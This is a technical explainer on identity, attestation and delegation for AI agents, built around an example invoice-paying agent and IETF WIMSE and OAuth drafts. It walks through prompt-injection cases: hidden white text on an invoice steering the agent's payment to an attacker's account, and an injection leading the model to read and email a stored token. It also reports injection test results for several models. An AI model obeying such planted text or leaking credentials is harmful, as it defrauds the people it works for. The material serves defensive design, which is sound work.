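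SPIRE's default settings don't suit AI agents that have only 30 seconds of work. The server and the node agents each refresh their entries every five seconds, so a new entry waits up to ten seconds, and about five on average, before the node agent can use it. Each AI agent would therefore spend about another five seconds waiting for its identity. At 333 new AI agents per second, about 1,700 would be waiting at any moment.

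Whether signing is a problem depends on how the administrator sets the parent ID. Suppose the 10,000 agents run on 200 machines. If each entry goes only to the machine where its agent runs, each node agent requests fewer than two certificates per second. The total of 333 per second would fit within SPIRE's default limit of 500 even if a load balancer made all the requests appear to come from one address. If all 200 machines share a parent, every node agent will request a certificate for every new entry. The server would then receive about 67,000 signing requests per second, and only one in 200 would produce a certificate for the machine that needs it.

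Example.com can't always send each entry to the right machine in advance, because Kubernetes may not have chosen the machine yet. An entry that uses the pod's unique ID as a selector can't be ready in advance either, because the ID doesn't exist until Kubernetes creates the pod. An orchestrator could choose a label for the pod first and register an entry that uses it, which would let some of the delay overlap with the pod's start-up.

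Credentials would also remain valid after their agents had finished. If 10,000 agents were running at any time and each ran for 30 seconds, SPIRE's default lifetime of one hour would leave 1.2 million certificates valid at once. A one-minute lifetime would reduce this to 20,000, and each agent would finish about when its first renewal came due.

Shorter lifetimes can't prevent new agents from being left without identities when the SPIRE server fails. Established workloads keep running on the certificates that node agents already hold, but a node agent can't get a certificate in advance for an AI agent that nobody has registered. If the server stopped for 30 seconds, nearly all of the 10,000 agents would finish during the outage, and their replacements would have no identity.

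Yaron Sheffer points out that a retired agent's identifier has to remain available for investigations, in a review that Bu (2026) quotes in full in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*. At 28.8 million new names per day, example.com would accumulate about 10.5 billion in a year. Recycling a pool of 10,000 names would go against Rosomakho and Salowey's advice that issuers not reassign a name to a different workload, since this can confuse audit records and give the new workload the old one's permissions.

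A session number in a separate claim avoids nearly all of this. The invoice agent's program can generate a random number in far less than a second, and no server has to register it or send it to 200 machines. The program still has to log the number, but example.com would need those logs either way. A separate SPIFFE ID makes more sense when a group of agents needs different permissions, as invoice-reader does, and one entry can serve the whole group.

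### One identifier per agent

Kasselman and colleagues require every AI agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE ID. They want the identifier to stay the same for the life of the workload identity, because access rules, delegation and audit records depend on it.

The rule sets how many identifiers an agent has but doesn't define what counts as one agent. Example.com could treat the whole deployment as one agent and give all ten replicas the same identifier, or treat each replica as an agent and give each a different one. Both would follow the rule, since a WIMSE identifier can refer to either a deployment or a replica. The rule is harder to apply to the hosting program with three agents. The draft defines an agent as a workload, and the program runs as a single operating system process, but the rule would seem to require three identifiers.

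Some participants at IETF 126 objected to the definition before the WIMSE group adopted the draft. The minutes identify several speakers only by first name. Andrew asked whether the authors could separate "agent" from "workload". Hank opposed adoption at that stage because, according to the minutes, the draft "conflates definition". Later in the meeting, Pam doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret would count as one.

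The minutes record no reply from the authors to any of the three. Rosomakho, who presented the draft, did tell another participant that it proposes nothing new and that formalizing any missing pieces would be separate work. Kasselman had made the fuller case in a March email, quoted in *Protocol view of agents* (Cao, 2026). Kasselman wrote that AI agents don't differ from other workloads in how they get identifiers and credentials, how they authenticate, or which authorization protocols they use. On this view, unpredictable behaviour calls for more detailed access policies, and managing many such policies would be difficult under any protocol.

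In the same thread, Chunchi Liu of Huawei agreed that an AI agent is a workload but listed two differences. An agent's behaviour is less predictable because it uses a language model, and an agent usually keeps memory and context, while cloud software is typically built to keep none. Solo.io's argument about replicas rests on the second difference, which more detailed access policies don't address.

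Kasselman's argument holds for the mechanics, since some program has to hold the private key and existing methods can give that program a name. But Hank's objection also has some merit, because people often use "agent" for something that outlasts any one process. Otsuka and colleagues treat agent identity and workload identity as different kinds. In their scheme, an agent is a configured deployment with its own instructions and tools, while a workload is a running process or container. If example.com changed the invoice agent's instructions overnight, it might have a different agent under the same workload identity. If it moved the agent to another cluster with a different trust domain, the workload identity would change without Ana noticing anything.

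Pam's question concerns a different case, an AI agent that logs in with a client ID and secret. The agent is still running software, so it fits the draft's definition, but the service it calls learns only that the caller has the secret. The service may have no way to find out what program the caller is or where it runs. In a review, Sheffer supports the draft but considers the workload model a much better fit for software that a company builds and runs itself than for AI agents it rents from a vendor, where the company may be unable to attest the agent or control its credentials. At the June meeting, Justin Richer had asked what it means for an agent to "look like a workload" and said that such a document has to avoid the cases it doesn't suit.

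OAuth has the same ambiguity. The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed OAuth client identifiers in a joint session at IETF 127 in November. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, an account of the meeting, that people have often failed to distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. Flanagan also doubts that every service needs to know both, and warns that identifiers linking an agent's activities across services could expose the person using it. If example.com's agent gave two outside suppliers the session number that its own payments tool needs for an audit, the suppliers could work out that they were dealing with the same conversation.

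## What attestation establishes about an agent

Before SPIRE gives the invoice agent its SVID, it checks where the agent's process runs and under which account. Whether the agent then pays the right supplier also depends on its code, model, instructions, tools and memory, and on the text of the invoices it reads. Attestation covers some of these better than others:

| What shapes the agent's behaviour | Ordinary SPIRE checks | Hardware attestation | Can it change after SPIRE issues the SVID? |
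|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Yes, if the registration entry lists the program file or image | Yes | Only if somebody alters the running program |
| Container image | Yes, if the entry lists it | Yes, if the hardware measures it | No, a new image needs a new container |
| Model and version | No | Only if the model runs on the attested hardware | Yes, if another company hosts the model |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Only if it is part of a listed image | Only if the hardware measures it | Yes, if the program loads it from a file or database |
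| Tools | Only a tool list built into a listed image | Only local tools | Yes, remote tools can change at any time |
| Memory | No | No | Yes, as the agent works |
| Incoming text | No | No | Yes, with every document and message |

Even the first two rows depend on what the administrator lists in the entry. The sample entry for the invoice agent lists only a namespace and a service account, so a developer could replace the image and the new program would get the same SVID.

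Hardware attestation can check the code without trusting the machine's operating system. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program from other software. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the result to produce a statement called evidence. Slides from IETF 123 describe the next step, remote attestation, in which an outside service called a verifier assesses the evidence.

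Example.com could include the system prompt in the measured files. Changing one sentence of the prompt would then change the hash, and the agent would get no credential until somebody approved the new version. This would catch secret edits to the prompt, but every legitimate edit would need approval too.

The model is harder to attest because it usually runs on a provider's servers, which attesting the invoice agent does not cover. The provider could replace the model without changing any hash at example.com. If example.com ran the model in its own TEE, the hardware could measure the model's files. That would establish which model was running, but not how it would respond to a new invoice.

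In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) argues that a traditional workload's identity confirms what it is, but that an AI agent's behaviour also matters. South suggests adding the model's name, provider and version to the agent's identity token. The payments tool could then refuse agents that use a model example.com hasn't tested. With a hosted model, though, SPIRE couldn't confirm these details, because they would come from the agent's settings or the provider's statements.

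### A valid request that nobody wanted

Suppose an attacker breaks into a supplier's mailbox and sends example.com an invoice for €900. A line of white text on the invoice's white background says that the supplier has changed banks and gives the attacker's account number. The sub-agent extracts all the text, including the hidden line, and returns the new account number along with the amount. The invoice agent's model selects a payment to that account, and the program signs and sends the request.

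The payments tool's checks all pass. The Workload Identity Token is genuine, and SPIRE issued it to the right program in the right pod. The HTTP signature covers the account number, but the program signed the request after the model had chosen the account. The audience is correct and the nonce is new. If the agent ran in a TEE, hardware attestation would correctly show that the approved program was running. Ana did ask the agent to pay this month's suppliers, so proof of that request would be genuine too.

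Giving the sub-agent its own identity doesn't help here. The payments tool can refuse requests from invoice-reader, but invoice-reader never contacts it. The sub-agent passes the false account number to an agent that is allowed to make payments.

In the €900 case the attacker never has the invoice agent's key. The rightful holder uses it on the attacker's behalf, which security engineers call a confused deputy. Short lifetimes and proof of possession help against a thief who copies a key or token and uses it from somewhere else. They don't help here, because SPIRE will keep renewing the agent's certificate and the program will sign a new proof for each wrong payment. In either case an administrator can block the agent's name once somebody notices the problem, but misuse may be harder to spot than theft because the requests come from the usual machine.

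### Keeping credentials away from the model

In a June 2026 review on the IETF's WIMSE mailing list, Yaron Sheffer asked for an explicit ban on giving the model access to credentials, since the model is the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection. The July version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues contains such a ban. It covers the agent's own credentials and any others needed to reach tools and services, so it applies to an old API key for an email tool as well as to the SVID.

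A company can break this rule by accident. Suppose a helper program writes the invoice agent's JWT-SVID to a file, and the agent has a tool that reads files. A prompt injection could lead the model to open that file. The agent's program would then add the token to the model's context and send it to the model provider with the next call. If the model then selected the email tool, the agent's program might send the token to the attacker. A tool that runs shell commands could expose credentials in environment variables the same way. Example.com therefore has to keep credentials out of the prompt and everything the model's tools can read.

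### A separate component that holds the keys

Replying to Sheffer on the IETF list, Songbo Bu proposed treating the part of an agent that deals with the model as untrusted. That part would hold no keys and would send a constrained request to a separate component. The separate component would hold the signing keys and tokens, apply its own policy and be able to refuse the request.

For the invoice agent, such a request might contain only three fields:

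```
supplier : 2207
invoice  : 88-1043
amount   : 900.00 EUR
```

There is no field for an account number, so the key-holding component looks up the supplier's account in example.com's own records, confirms that nobody has paid the invoice, and signs the payment. The attacker's hidden line now has no effect, because the model can't choose where the money goes. But if the hidden text led the model to pay €1,900 instead of €900, the component would catch the error only if it could compare the amount with something reliable, such as a purchase order.

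The design prevents the theft of keys through the model or the program around it, but it prevents misuse only when the policy can distinguish a wrong request from a right one. South describes a similar division for access control in general, where one component intercepts requests and another decides whether to allow them.

The two parts also need separate identities in SPIRE, or the untrusted part could fetch the key itself. Example.com could run the key-holding component in its own pod under a service account called payment-signer, and have the payments tool accept payments only from that component's identity.

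Kasselman and colleagues also suggest keeping private keys in a security chip or secure enclave where one is available. This makes a key harder to copy, but an intruder who has compromised the program can use it just as easily.

### Hardware evidence when a credential is issued

A draft by Kasselman and colleagues uses the term posture assessment for checking an agent's software and surroundings before issuing a credential. The result can affect whether the agent gets a credential, which name the credential contains and how long it lasts. For example, an invoice agent with good hardware evidence could get a name that the payments tool accepts, while the same program on an ordinary machine could get one that only lets it read invoices. The draft doesn't require any particular kind of evidence, but it suggests that riskier deployments may need several independent signals.

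*Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads* (Novak and Birkholz, 2026) describes how identical copies of a program running in TEEs can obtain WIMSE credentials. The properties that the copies must share can include the location of the hardware. *WIMSE Extensions for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, 2026) reports a wider review by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, of where the WIMSE architecture needs extending for such workloads.

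In slides from IETF 123, a security architect at JPMorgan Chase explained why a large bank might want this. The slides describe a company with thousands of applications in more than a hundred jurisdictions. One slide gives the example of being told to install unexplained software on a reverse proxy (a server that receives traffic for other servers) or stop operating in the country. A bank in that position can't fully trust its own machines, and hardware evidence would let it withhold credentials from altered programs. This is a good reason to use TEEs, but it has little to do with prompt injection.

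### Evidence with every request

A workload can have a valid identity and prove that it holds the key while running on a compromised machine. To address this, *WIMSE Workload Attestation* (Reddy and Ritz, 2026) proposes sending hardware evidence in an HTTP header with each request. The proxy in front of the payments tool can pass that header on. Others are working on adding evidence to TLS, but that evidence would stop at the proxy.

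For a payment, the method works like this:

1. At start-up, the invoice agent generates its key pair inside a TEE and gets a Workload Identity Token (WIT).
2. For each request, it creates a Workload Proof Token (WPT) with a fresh identifier.
3. It asks the TEE for evidence that contains this identifier, the agent's public key and a description of how the hardware protects the private key.
4. It sends the WIT, the WPT and the evidence to the payments tool in separate headers.
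5. The tool checks the two tokens, then sends the evidence to a verifier along with the WPT's identifier and the public key from the WIT.
6. The verifier confirms that both match the evidence, and the tool applies its own policy to the verifier's findings.

Alternatively, the agent can first send the evidence to the verifier and then attach the verifier's signed result to the request. Both versions require a call to the verifier for every request, so a task with 40 tool calls would need 40 checks. Reddy and Ritz give no timings for these checks. A tool that requires attestation must reject any request without it, because otherwise a malicious proxy could bypass the check by deleting the header.

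The draft needs more work before anyone could rely on it. According to the draft, it also works with HTTP signatures, but all its steps use the WPT's identifier, which a request signed that way doesn't have. It also predates the WPT's move to the Authorization header. It is an individual proposal, and the June version expires on 9 December 2026.

*Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)* (Zhu and Jin, 2026) puts the measurements in the WIT itself. The payments tool could then apply a simple policy without immediately fetching the full evidence. But a WIT typically lasts for hours, so the measurements could be hours old when the tool reads them.

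### The objections at IETF 126

Reddy presented the per-request proposal at IETF 126. According to the IETF's minutes, a participant named Usama objected that the evidence must be tied to the session, and mentioned a related published vulnerability. The minutes contain no details of the attack, but the usual concern is that an attacker on a compromised machine obtains genuine evidence from a healthy one and presents it as their own. If the evidence is tied to a particular TLS connection, the attacker can't use it on another. Reddy replied that a unique nonce in each request binds the evidence to that request.

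That answers only part of the objection. The nonce is the WPT's identifier, and the WPT doesn't cover the request body. A compromised proxy could therefore change the payment and leave fresh, genuine evidence attached. The nonce also shows only that the evidence is recent. To show that the machine described in the evidence holds the key that signed the WPT, the evidence has to tie that key to the machine.

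Another participant, recorded as Hank B., objected to this step and called combining platform and key "complicated or impossible". The draft lends the objection some support, since Reddy and Ritz acknowledge that the existing standard for such evidence shows how to include a key only in an example and has no standard way to describe how the hardware protects it. They point to another of Reddy's drafts as one way to fill the gap. Until engineers agree on a method, two products could both send "hardware evidence" that means quite different things.

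A later draft, *Bridging Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocol Proxies* (Ritz, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), responds more directly to the concern about sessions. It proposes an end-to-end encrypted channel through a proxy, so that evidence stays tied to the real endpoints. The proxy has to support this channel, whereas the WIMSE proposal works with existing proxies as long as they pass the headers on. Example.com could use such a channel with its own proxy, but it might not be able to persuade an outside supplier to change its proxy.

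### Repeating the checks

Kasselman and colleagues want posture checks at every renewal as well as at first issuance. With SPIRE's default settings, that would mean a check about every half hour. An agent that failed a check could keep using its existing certificate until the certificate expired.

A repeated check can also miss a change if it doesn't measure what changed. A TEE's launch measurement, for example, stays the same while the program runs. If the invoice agent loaded new instructions from a database at 10:00, the check at 10:30 would return the same hash as before. Detecting the change would require measuring the current instructions.

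In the same June review, Sheffer also asked for the draft to mention live checks tied to individual messages, with a fresh attestation inside the WPT or HTTP signature, particularly for high-risk requests. The July version still describes posture checks only at issuance and renewal, though it lets other systems report risks in between. According to Stride and Richer, Jeff Lombardo explained at the June meeting that such a report could lead to revoking an agent's credentials and re-evaluating the agent before issuing new ones.

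These reports can cover an agent's behavior as well as the software it runs. A monitoring system might detect that the invoice agent had paid three unfamiliar accounts in a minute and have it cut off, but example.com would already have lost those three payments.

### Authorizing each tool call

Checking each tool call before it runs could stop the first payment. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) builds and tests a gateway that does this on a separate machine, where the agent has no credentials to change the rules.

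The gateway first establishes which user is making the request. Each user's software authenticates every message to the agent with that user's secret key. The first valid message ties the session to that user, and each tool call must refer to the latest valid message. Text in a document therefore carries no authority, even if it is written as though it came from the owner. The gateway then checks whether the user's role permits the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable (for example, whether a payment goes to an approved recipient), and whether the user has made too many calls. It blocks any tool that the policy doesn't list.

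Kodathala first tested 15 models without the gateway on eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead AI agents in a live environment. Each model faced each attack five times and failed if it made a dangerous tool call in any of the five runs. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model tested, refused four. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three.

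With the gateway in place, none of the attacks reached a tool, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. That figure almost certainly excludes a network trip to a separate machine, so the delay in practice would be longer. The perfect score follows from the set-up, because the gateway treated the caller as someone other than the owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner. Kodathala acknowledges this and argues that the useful result is consistency, since the outcome no longer depends on the model.

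A test with longer documents supports that argument. Kodathala hid an instruction to leak data in an otherwise harmless log and lengthened the log from about 500 to 48,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). DeepSeek V4 Pro refused at the shortest length but attempted the leak at every longer one. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts across five models.

Authenticating users matters most when an outsider poses as someone with more authority. In a test of nine attacks based on the same study, the full design blocked all of them, while rules about arguments alone blocked four. In the other five, the attacker used a tool the owner was allowed to use, so the gateway had to identify the requester. Delegation tokens without rules about arguments blocked none, although such tokens are meant to work alongside a policy. Kodathala rebuilt these alternatives from their designs instead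 of running the original systems, so the comparison is mainly useful for showing what each part contributes.

The €900 payment is different because the attacker doesn't pose as another user. The agent is already working for Ana, and the hidden text takes advantage of Ana's authority. Kodathala's closest test to this case used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. Kodathala compared it with no defence and with spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Each combination of model and defence faced 20 pairings of a user's task with an injection:

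| Model | Defence | Successful attacks | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

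The gateway blocked seven tool calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. But no attack succeeded without a defence either, so the test can't show that the gateway lowered the success rate. The gateway also caused one legitimate payment to a new recipient to fail, which reduced the completion rate from 100% to 80% for both models. Since one failure lowered the rate by 20 percentage points, that part of the test probably had only five tasks.

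Kodathala says that the list of known recipients blocked the calls and that authenticating the user added nothing. Any gateway with the same list would have blocked the same calls. For example.com, a similar list would stop the payment to the attacker's account. It would also delay the first payment to every new supplier until somebody added the supplier to the list, which would require confirming the account number by some means other than the invoice.

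The gateway also checks each call separately, so a series of permitted calls can still do harm. Ten payments to a known supplier might each pass when Ana wanted only one. A rate limit would reduce the damage but could also block legitimate payments, because an invoice agent that is working correctly may well make ten in a row on the last working day of the month.

The gateway can check only the calls that reach it. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools and never went through the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is for the gateway to hold all credentials and add them to a request only after approving it, much as Bu suggested. A built-in tool could then reach the payments service but would have no credential to present. It could still delete files on the agent's machine, because that takes no credential.

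## How an agent shows on whose behalf it acts

The invoice agent's SVID proves to the payments tool which agent is calling, but it contains nothing about Ana. The agent would present the same credential whether Ana, a colleague from another department or nobody had asked for the payment. IETF's *Identity Propagation Context* (2026), a draft from Ericsson, makes the same point about SPIFFE in general. It adds that some platforms, such as Google Cloud, already give each AI agent its own SPIFFE identity but can't pass on the whole chain from a person to an agent to a sub-agent.

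The payments tool needs Ana's identity to check whether she is allowed to make a payment, since she may have permission to pay suppliers but not salaries. It also needs to record her identity so that an auditor can later see who started each payment.

### Borrowing Ana's token or naming both parties

The easiest solution is for the invoice agent to send the payments tool Ana's own access token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) calls this impersonation. Within the rights the token grants, the payments tool can't distinguish the agent from Ana. The authorization server can reduce the risk by issuing a token with few permissions, a short lifetime or a single use. Even so, the tool's log would show Ana making a payment that the model selected, and if she denied asking for it, the log couldn't show whether she had. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) points out that any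 further agents are hidden behind the same identity, and that an attacker who takes over the agent can do everything the user's token allows.

In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both parties. The `sub` claim identifies Ana as the subject, and the `act` claim identifies the invoice agent as the actor.

In a token exchange request, the invoice agent sends Ana's token as the subject token and can add its own JWT-SVID as the actor token. Without an actor token, delegation is impossible, according to Jones and colleagues, and the agent can only get an impersonation token. Even when the agent sends both, the authorization server decides whether the token it issues identifies both Ana and the agent.

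### The tokens from Ana to the payments tool

Suppose example.com gives the sub-agent one more job. It still runs in its own pod as invoice-reader, but before it returns an amount, it checks with the payments tool whether somebody has already paid the invoice. It needs to read payment records but never to create a payment. The main claims at each step might be as follows, with the agents' SPIFFE IDs shortened to the last part:

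```
1. Ana's token, sent to the invoice agent
  sub     : ana@example.com
  aud     : invoice-agent
  scope   : payments.create payments.read payroll.read
  may_act : invoice-agent

2. The invoice agent's token, sent to the sub-agent
  sub     : ana@example.com
  aud     : invoice-reader
  scope   : payments.create payments.read
  act     : invoice-agent
  may_act : invoice-reader

3. The sub-agent's token, sent to the payments tool
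  sub     : ana@example.com
  aud     : payments tool
  scope   : payments.read
  act     : invoice-reader
    act   : invoice-agent
```

The invoice agent exchanges Ana's token for the second token and sends that to the sub-agent with the task. The sub-agent then exchanges the second token for the third. Each exchange adds an actor, but Ana remains the subject. The outermost act claim identifies the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it, with the oldest deepest.

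The optional may_act claim lists who may become the next actor. RFC 8693 requires the authorization server to validate the subject token and the actor token, but leaves checking whether the two belong together to local policy. Suppose a compromised travel agent steals Ana's first token and presents it with its own JWT-SVID. Both tokens are genuine, so a careless server could issue a new one stating that Ana had delegated to the travel agent. If the may_act claim in Ana's token lists only the invoice agent, the server can detect that the travel agent is not allowed to act for her.

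Under RFC 8693, the payments tool must base its decision only on the third token's top-level claims and current actor. It can use Ana's name, the scope and the name invoice-reader. It can log the nested invoice-agent entry but can't use it in the decision, so it can't have a rule that accepts the sub-agent only when the invoice agent started it.

The standard doesn't state the reason for this limit, but there is a sensible one. The payments tool can authenticate the sub-agent directly, through mutual TLS or a WIMSE proof, and compare the result with the act claim. It can't do that for the invoice agent, which isn't making the request and hasn't signed its own entry. If the tool skips the comparison and the third token isn't bound to a key, any workload that steals the token can use it.

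Some recent drafts try to make the whole chain more useful. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and checking the path from one exchange to the next. Their draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defines six profiles, some of which reveal the full path to the recipient and others only part. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that OAuth has no consistent way to use the `act` claim across different kinds of token.

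### Permissions that shrink at each step

The scopes in the sample follow a rule that Red Hat calls permission intersection. An agent working for a user gets only the permissions that both of them have. At example.com, the permissions might be:

| Party | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Ana | payments.create, payments.read, payroll.read |
| Invoice agent | payments.create, payments.read, suppliers.read |
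| Sub-agent | payments.read, suppliers.read |

Ana and the invoice agent share two permissions, so the second token contains those two. Adding the sub-agent leaves only payments.read. Each additional agent can only remove permissions.

Red Hat tested the idea in a demonstration with five documents. A user called Bob, who works with finance and administration, can open three of them directly. Through an agent limited to finance and engineering, he can open only two, because the agent has no access to the administration document. Another agent has access to every department, but it can't show Bob the personnel guidelines because he has no right to see them.

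Red Hat's policy engine intersects the permissions of every actor in the chain, which conflicts with RFC 8693's rule about earlier actors. Example.com can get the same result within the standard by having the authorization server narrow the scope at each exchange. Let *S*₀ be the scope of Ana's token and *A*ₖ the permissions of the *k*-th agent. If the server always issues

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ ∩ *A*ₖ

then after *n* agents the scope is

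*S*ₙ = *S*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

which is the intersection of the whole chain. The scope is a top-level claim, so the payments tool may use it. RFC 8693 doesn't require this narrowing, so an administrator has to configure it.

Red Hat's method lets an administrator take a permission away from an agent faster than this one does. Its policy engine looks up permissions when a request arrives, so the change applies to the agent's next request, whereas a token that the server has already issued keeps its scope until it expires.

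Intersection can also remove too much access. Both agents are allowed to read supplier records, but Ana isn't, so neither agent can look up a supplier's bank details while working for her. Example.com would have to give Ana access to those records or let the invoice agent read them under its own authority. According to the IETF 126 minutes, a participant named George cautioned that permissions don't always narrow when a request crosses into another domain.

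The rule doesn't stop the €900 payment to the attacker's account either, because Ana and the invoice agent may both create payments.

### Kagenti and AuthBridge

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes how the same demonstration combines SPIFFE with token exchange. It runs on OpenShift and uses Kagenti, an open-source project for deploying and managing AI agents. A component called AuthBridge exchanges the tokens. When a user called Alice wants a document summarized, the request goes through these steps:

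1. Alice logs in through Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and gets an access token.
2. Alice selects an agent called summarizer-tech and sends it a request.
3. AuthBridge, in a proxy beside the agent service, intercepts the request and exchanges Alice's token at Keycloak for one that contains both names.
4. The agent service sends the new token to the document service over mutual TLS, using its own X509-SVID.
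5. The document service checks the token's signature and asks the policy engine whether Alice and the agent may both open the document.

The agents contain no code for tokens or permissions, so developers can add any agent that supports A2A, a protocol for communication between AI agents. Kagenti discovers each new agent from a description that the agent publishes. The agent has no permissions until an administrator adds some to the policy, even if its name suggests broad access, as summarizer-everything does.

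In this design, SPIFFE identifies services, not individual agents. The certificate in step 4 belongs to the agent service, which acts as a gateway for several agents, and only the token contains the names of Alice and summarizer-tech. Kagenti can also give an agent its own SPIFFE identity where the deployment allows it. Red Hat decided against SPIFFE certificates for users because people log in and out too often for SPIRE's registration entries.

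Red Hat's claim that a stolen token "can't bypass mTLS" is true of an outsider with no certificate, but a compromised service in the same cluster has its own valid certificate and could use a stolen token if the document service accepts its connections. The document service can't prevent this by comparing the names in the certificate and the token, because they differ even in legitimate requests, where the certificate contains the agent service's name and the token contains the agent's. It would need a list of which services may present tokens for which agents.

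Red Hat's tokens also reverse RFC 8693's claims, putting the agent in sub and Alice in act. This works in the demonstration because its policy engine expects that order. A service that followed the standard would treat Alice as acting for the agent. With two agents in the chain, Alice would become a nested earlier actor, and the service would have to ignore Alice's permissions. A company adopting the design should swap the claims before connecting it to other software.

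The demonstration is not a supported product. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) extends it with a gateway for outside services that can't read these tokens. The gateway computes the intersection and returns a short-lived credential that the service accepts.

### Transaction tokens inside one trust domain

Exchanging a token at every step requires many calls to the authorization server. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a single exchange for each request handled inside one trust domain. The service that receives the request from outside exchanges the caller's access token for a transaction token, which every later service passes on unchanged. Ana's access token goes no further than the entry point, so an intruder in a later service can't steal it.

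For the €900 payment, a transaction token might contain:

```
aud    : example.com
txn    : 5b1e77c2...
sub    : ana
req_wl : invoice-agent
scope  : supplier.payment
tctx   : supplier 2207, invoice 88-1043, 900.00 EUR
iat    : 09:00
exp    : 09:05
```

The req_wl claim identifies the workload that requested the token, and txn is a unique number that lets an auditor find every step of the transaction. The tctx claim holds details that must not change during the transaction. If a compromised service changed the amount in the request to €90,000, the payments tool could detect this by comparing the request with the token.

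Transaction tokens suit conventional software better than AI agents. In the draft's example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares. The entry point can put the order details in the token because the customer chose them before the request arrived. Ana only asks the invoice agent to pay this month's suppliers, so the entry point can't include the amounts, which nobody knows until the sub-agent has read the invoices.

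Example.com could issue one token with a vague purpose at the start, or it could have the invoice agent request a new token for each payment. If the agent requests them, the model chooses the details that get signed, so a payment to the attacker's account would also get a valid transaction token. To connect the details to Ana, example.com would have to show each payment to Ana for approval before issuing the token.

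Since every service passes a transaction token on unchanged, the token doesn't list the agents it passes through. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the format to AI agents without adding a new token type. An IETF version of the same proposal keeps the user in the `sub` claim and puts the agent there only when the agent is working independently.

Transaction tokens must expire within minutes because an attacker can replay them. They don't replace the caller's own credential, so the payments tool would still authenticate the invoice agent with mutual TLS or a WIMSE proof, and use the transaction token to find out about Ana. In August 2026, the draft had the OAuth working group's consensus and was waiting for the write-up that accompanies it to the next stage of review.

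### Crossing to another authorization server

A transaction token from example.com is not valid anywhere else. Suppose that after paying a supplier, the invoice agent has to record the payment in another company's accounting service, which has its own authorization server. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine two existing OAuth requests to do this:

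1. The invoice agent exchanges its token at example.com's authorization server for a JWT grant addressed to the accounting service's authorization server.
2. It presents the grant to that server, which already trusts example.com's signing key.
3. The server identifies Ana from the grant and returns an access token for the accounting service.

Either authorization server can change the claims. Ana may be ana@example.com at one company and customer-4417 at the other, so one of the servers has to translate the identifier. Example.com's server can also leave out details that the accounting service doesn't need. A client can ask for fewer permissions than its original token had, and the servers have to make sure it doesn't get more.

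The draft does not define how to represent the translated claims, so an AI agent's identity could be lost. If example.com's server left out the act claim, or the accounting service's server failed to copy it into the access token, the token would name only Ana, and delegation would have become impersonation. To prevent this, the two companies have to agree in advance to keep the invoice agent's name.

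The grant is a bearer token, so Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest giving it a short lifetime (60 seconds in their example), allowing it to be used only once and authenticating the client that presents it. They also recommend addressing each grant to only one authorization server. If example.com addressed a grant to both the accounting service and a bank, the accounting service's server could present it to the bank's server.

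The identity chaining draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues is close to becoming a standard. By August 2026, the IETF had approved it and it was awaiting publication. The IETF's announcement refers to many implementations, including Keycloak 26.5.

### A credential that names the owner

The AIMS draft leaves the details of delegation to OAuth, according to IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026). That document is one of several drafts that propose those details. Other proposals start from the agent's own credential instead of an OAuth token.

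*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) proposes that an agent's credential also identify its owner. This "dual-identity credential" contains the names and public keys of both the agent and the owner, and the identity server issues it only after the owner has signed the request. In one of the paper's examples, a campus network has to decide where to connect an AI agent. If the credential gives only the agent's name, the network might treat the agent as a guest. If it also shows that the agent represents Alice from research and development, the network can connect the agent to that department's section.

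Ni and Liu, who both work at Huawei, describe three ways to collect the owner's signature:

| Who asks the owner | How it works | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The owner signs on the same machine, for example with a hardware security key | A rogue agent talks the owner into signing, or an attacker steals an unprotected key |
| A proxy that passes on the request | The owner acts as a gateway and signs requests that meet company policy | An attacker who takes over the gateway can approve any agent, or can block them all by overloading it |
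| The identity server | The server pauses and contacts the owner separately | An attacker forges or replays the owner's answer |

In their October 2025 version, they had asked how users could sign such requests in practice. The hardware key is a reasonable answer for a coding agent on Ana's laptop but less practical for the invoice agent, which serves the whole accounts department. Either every employee would have to sign a separate credential, or the department would have to be the owner, in which case the credential wouldn't identify Ana.

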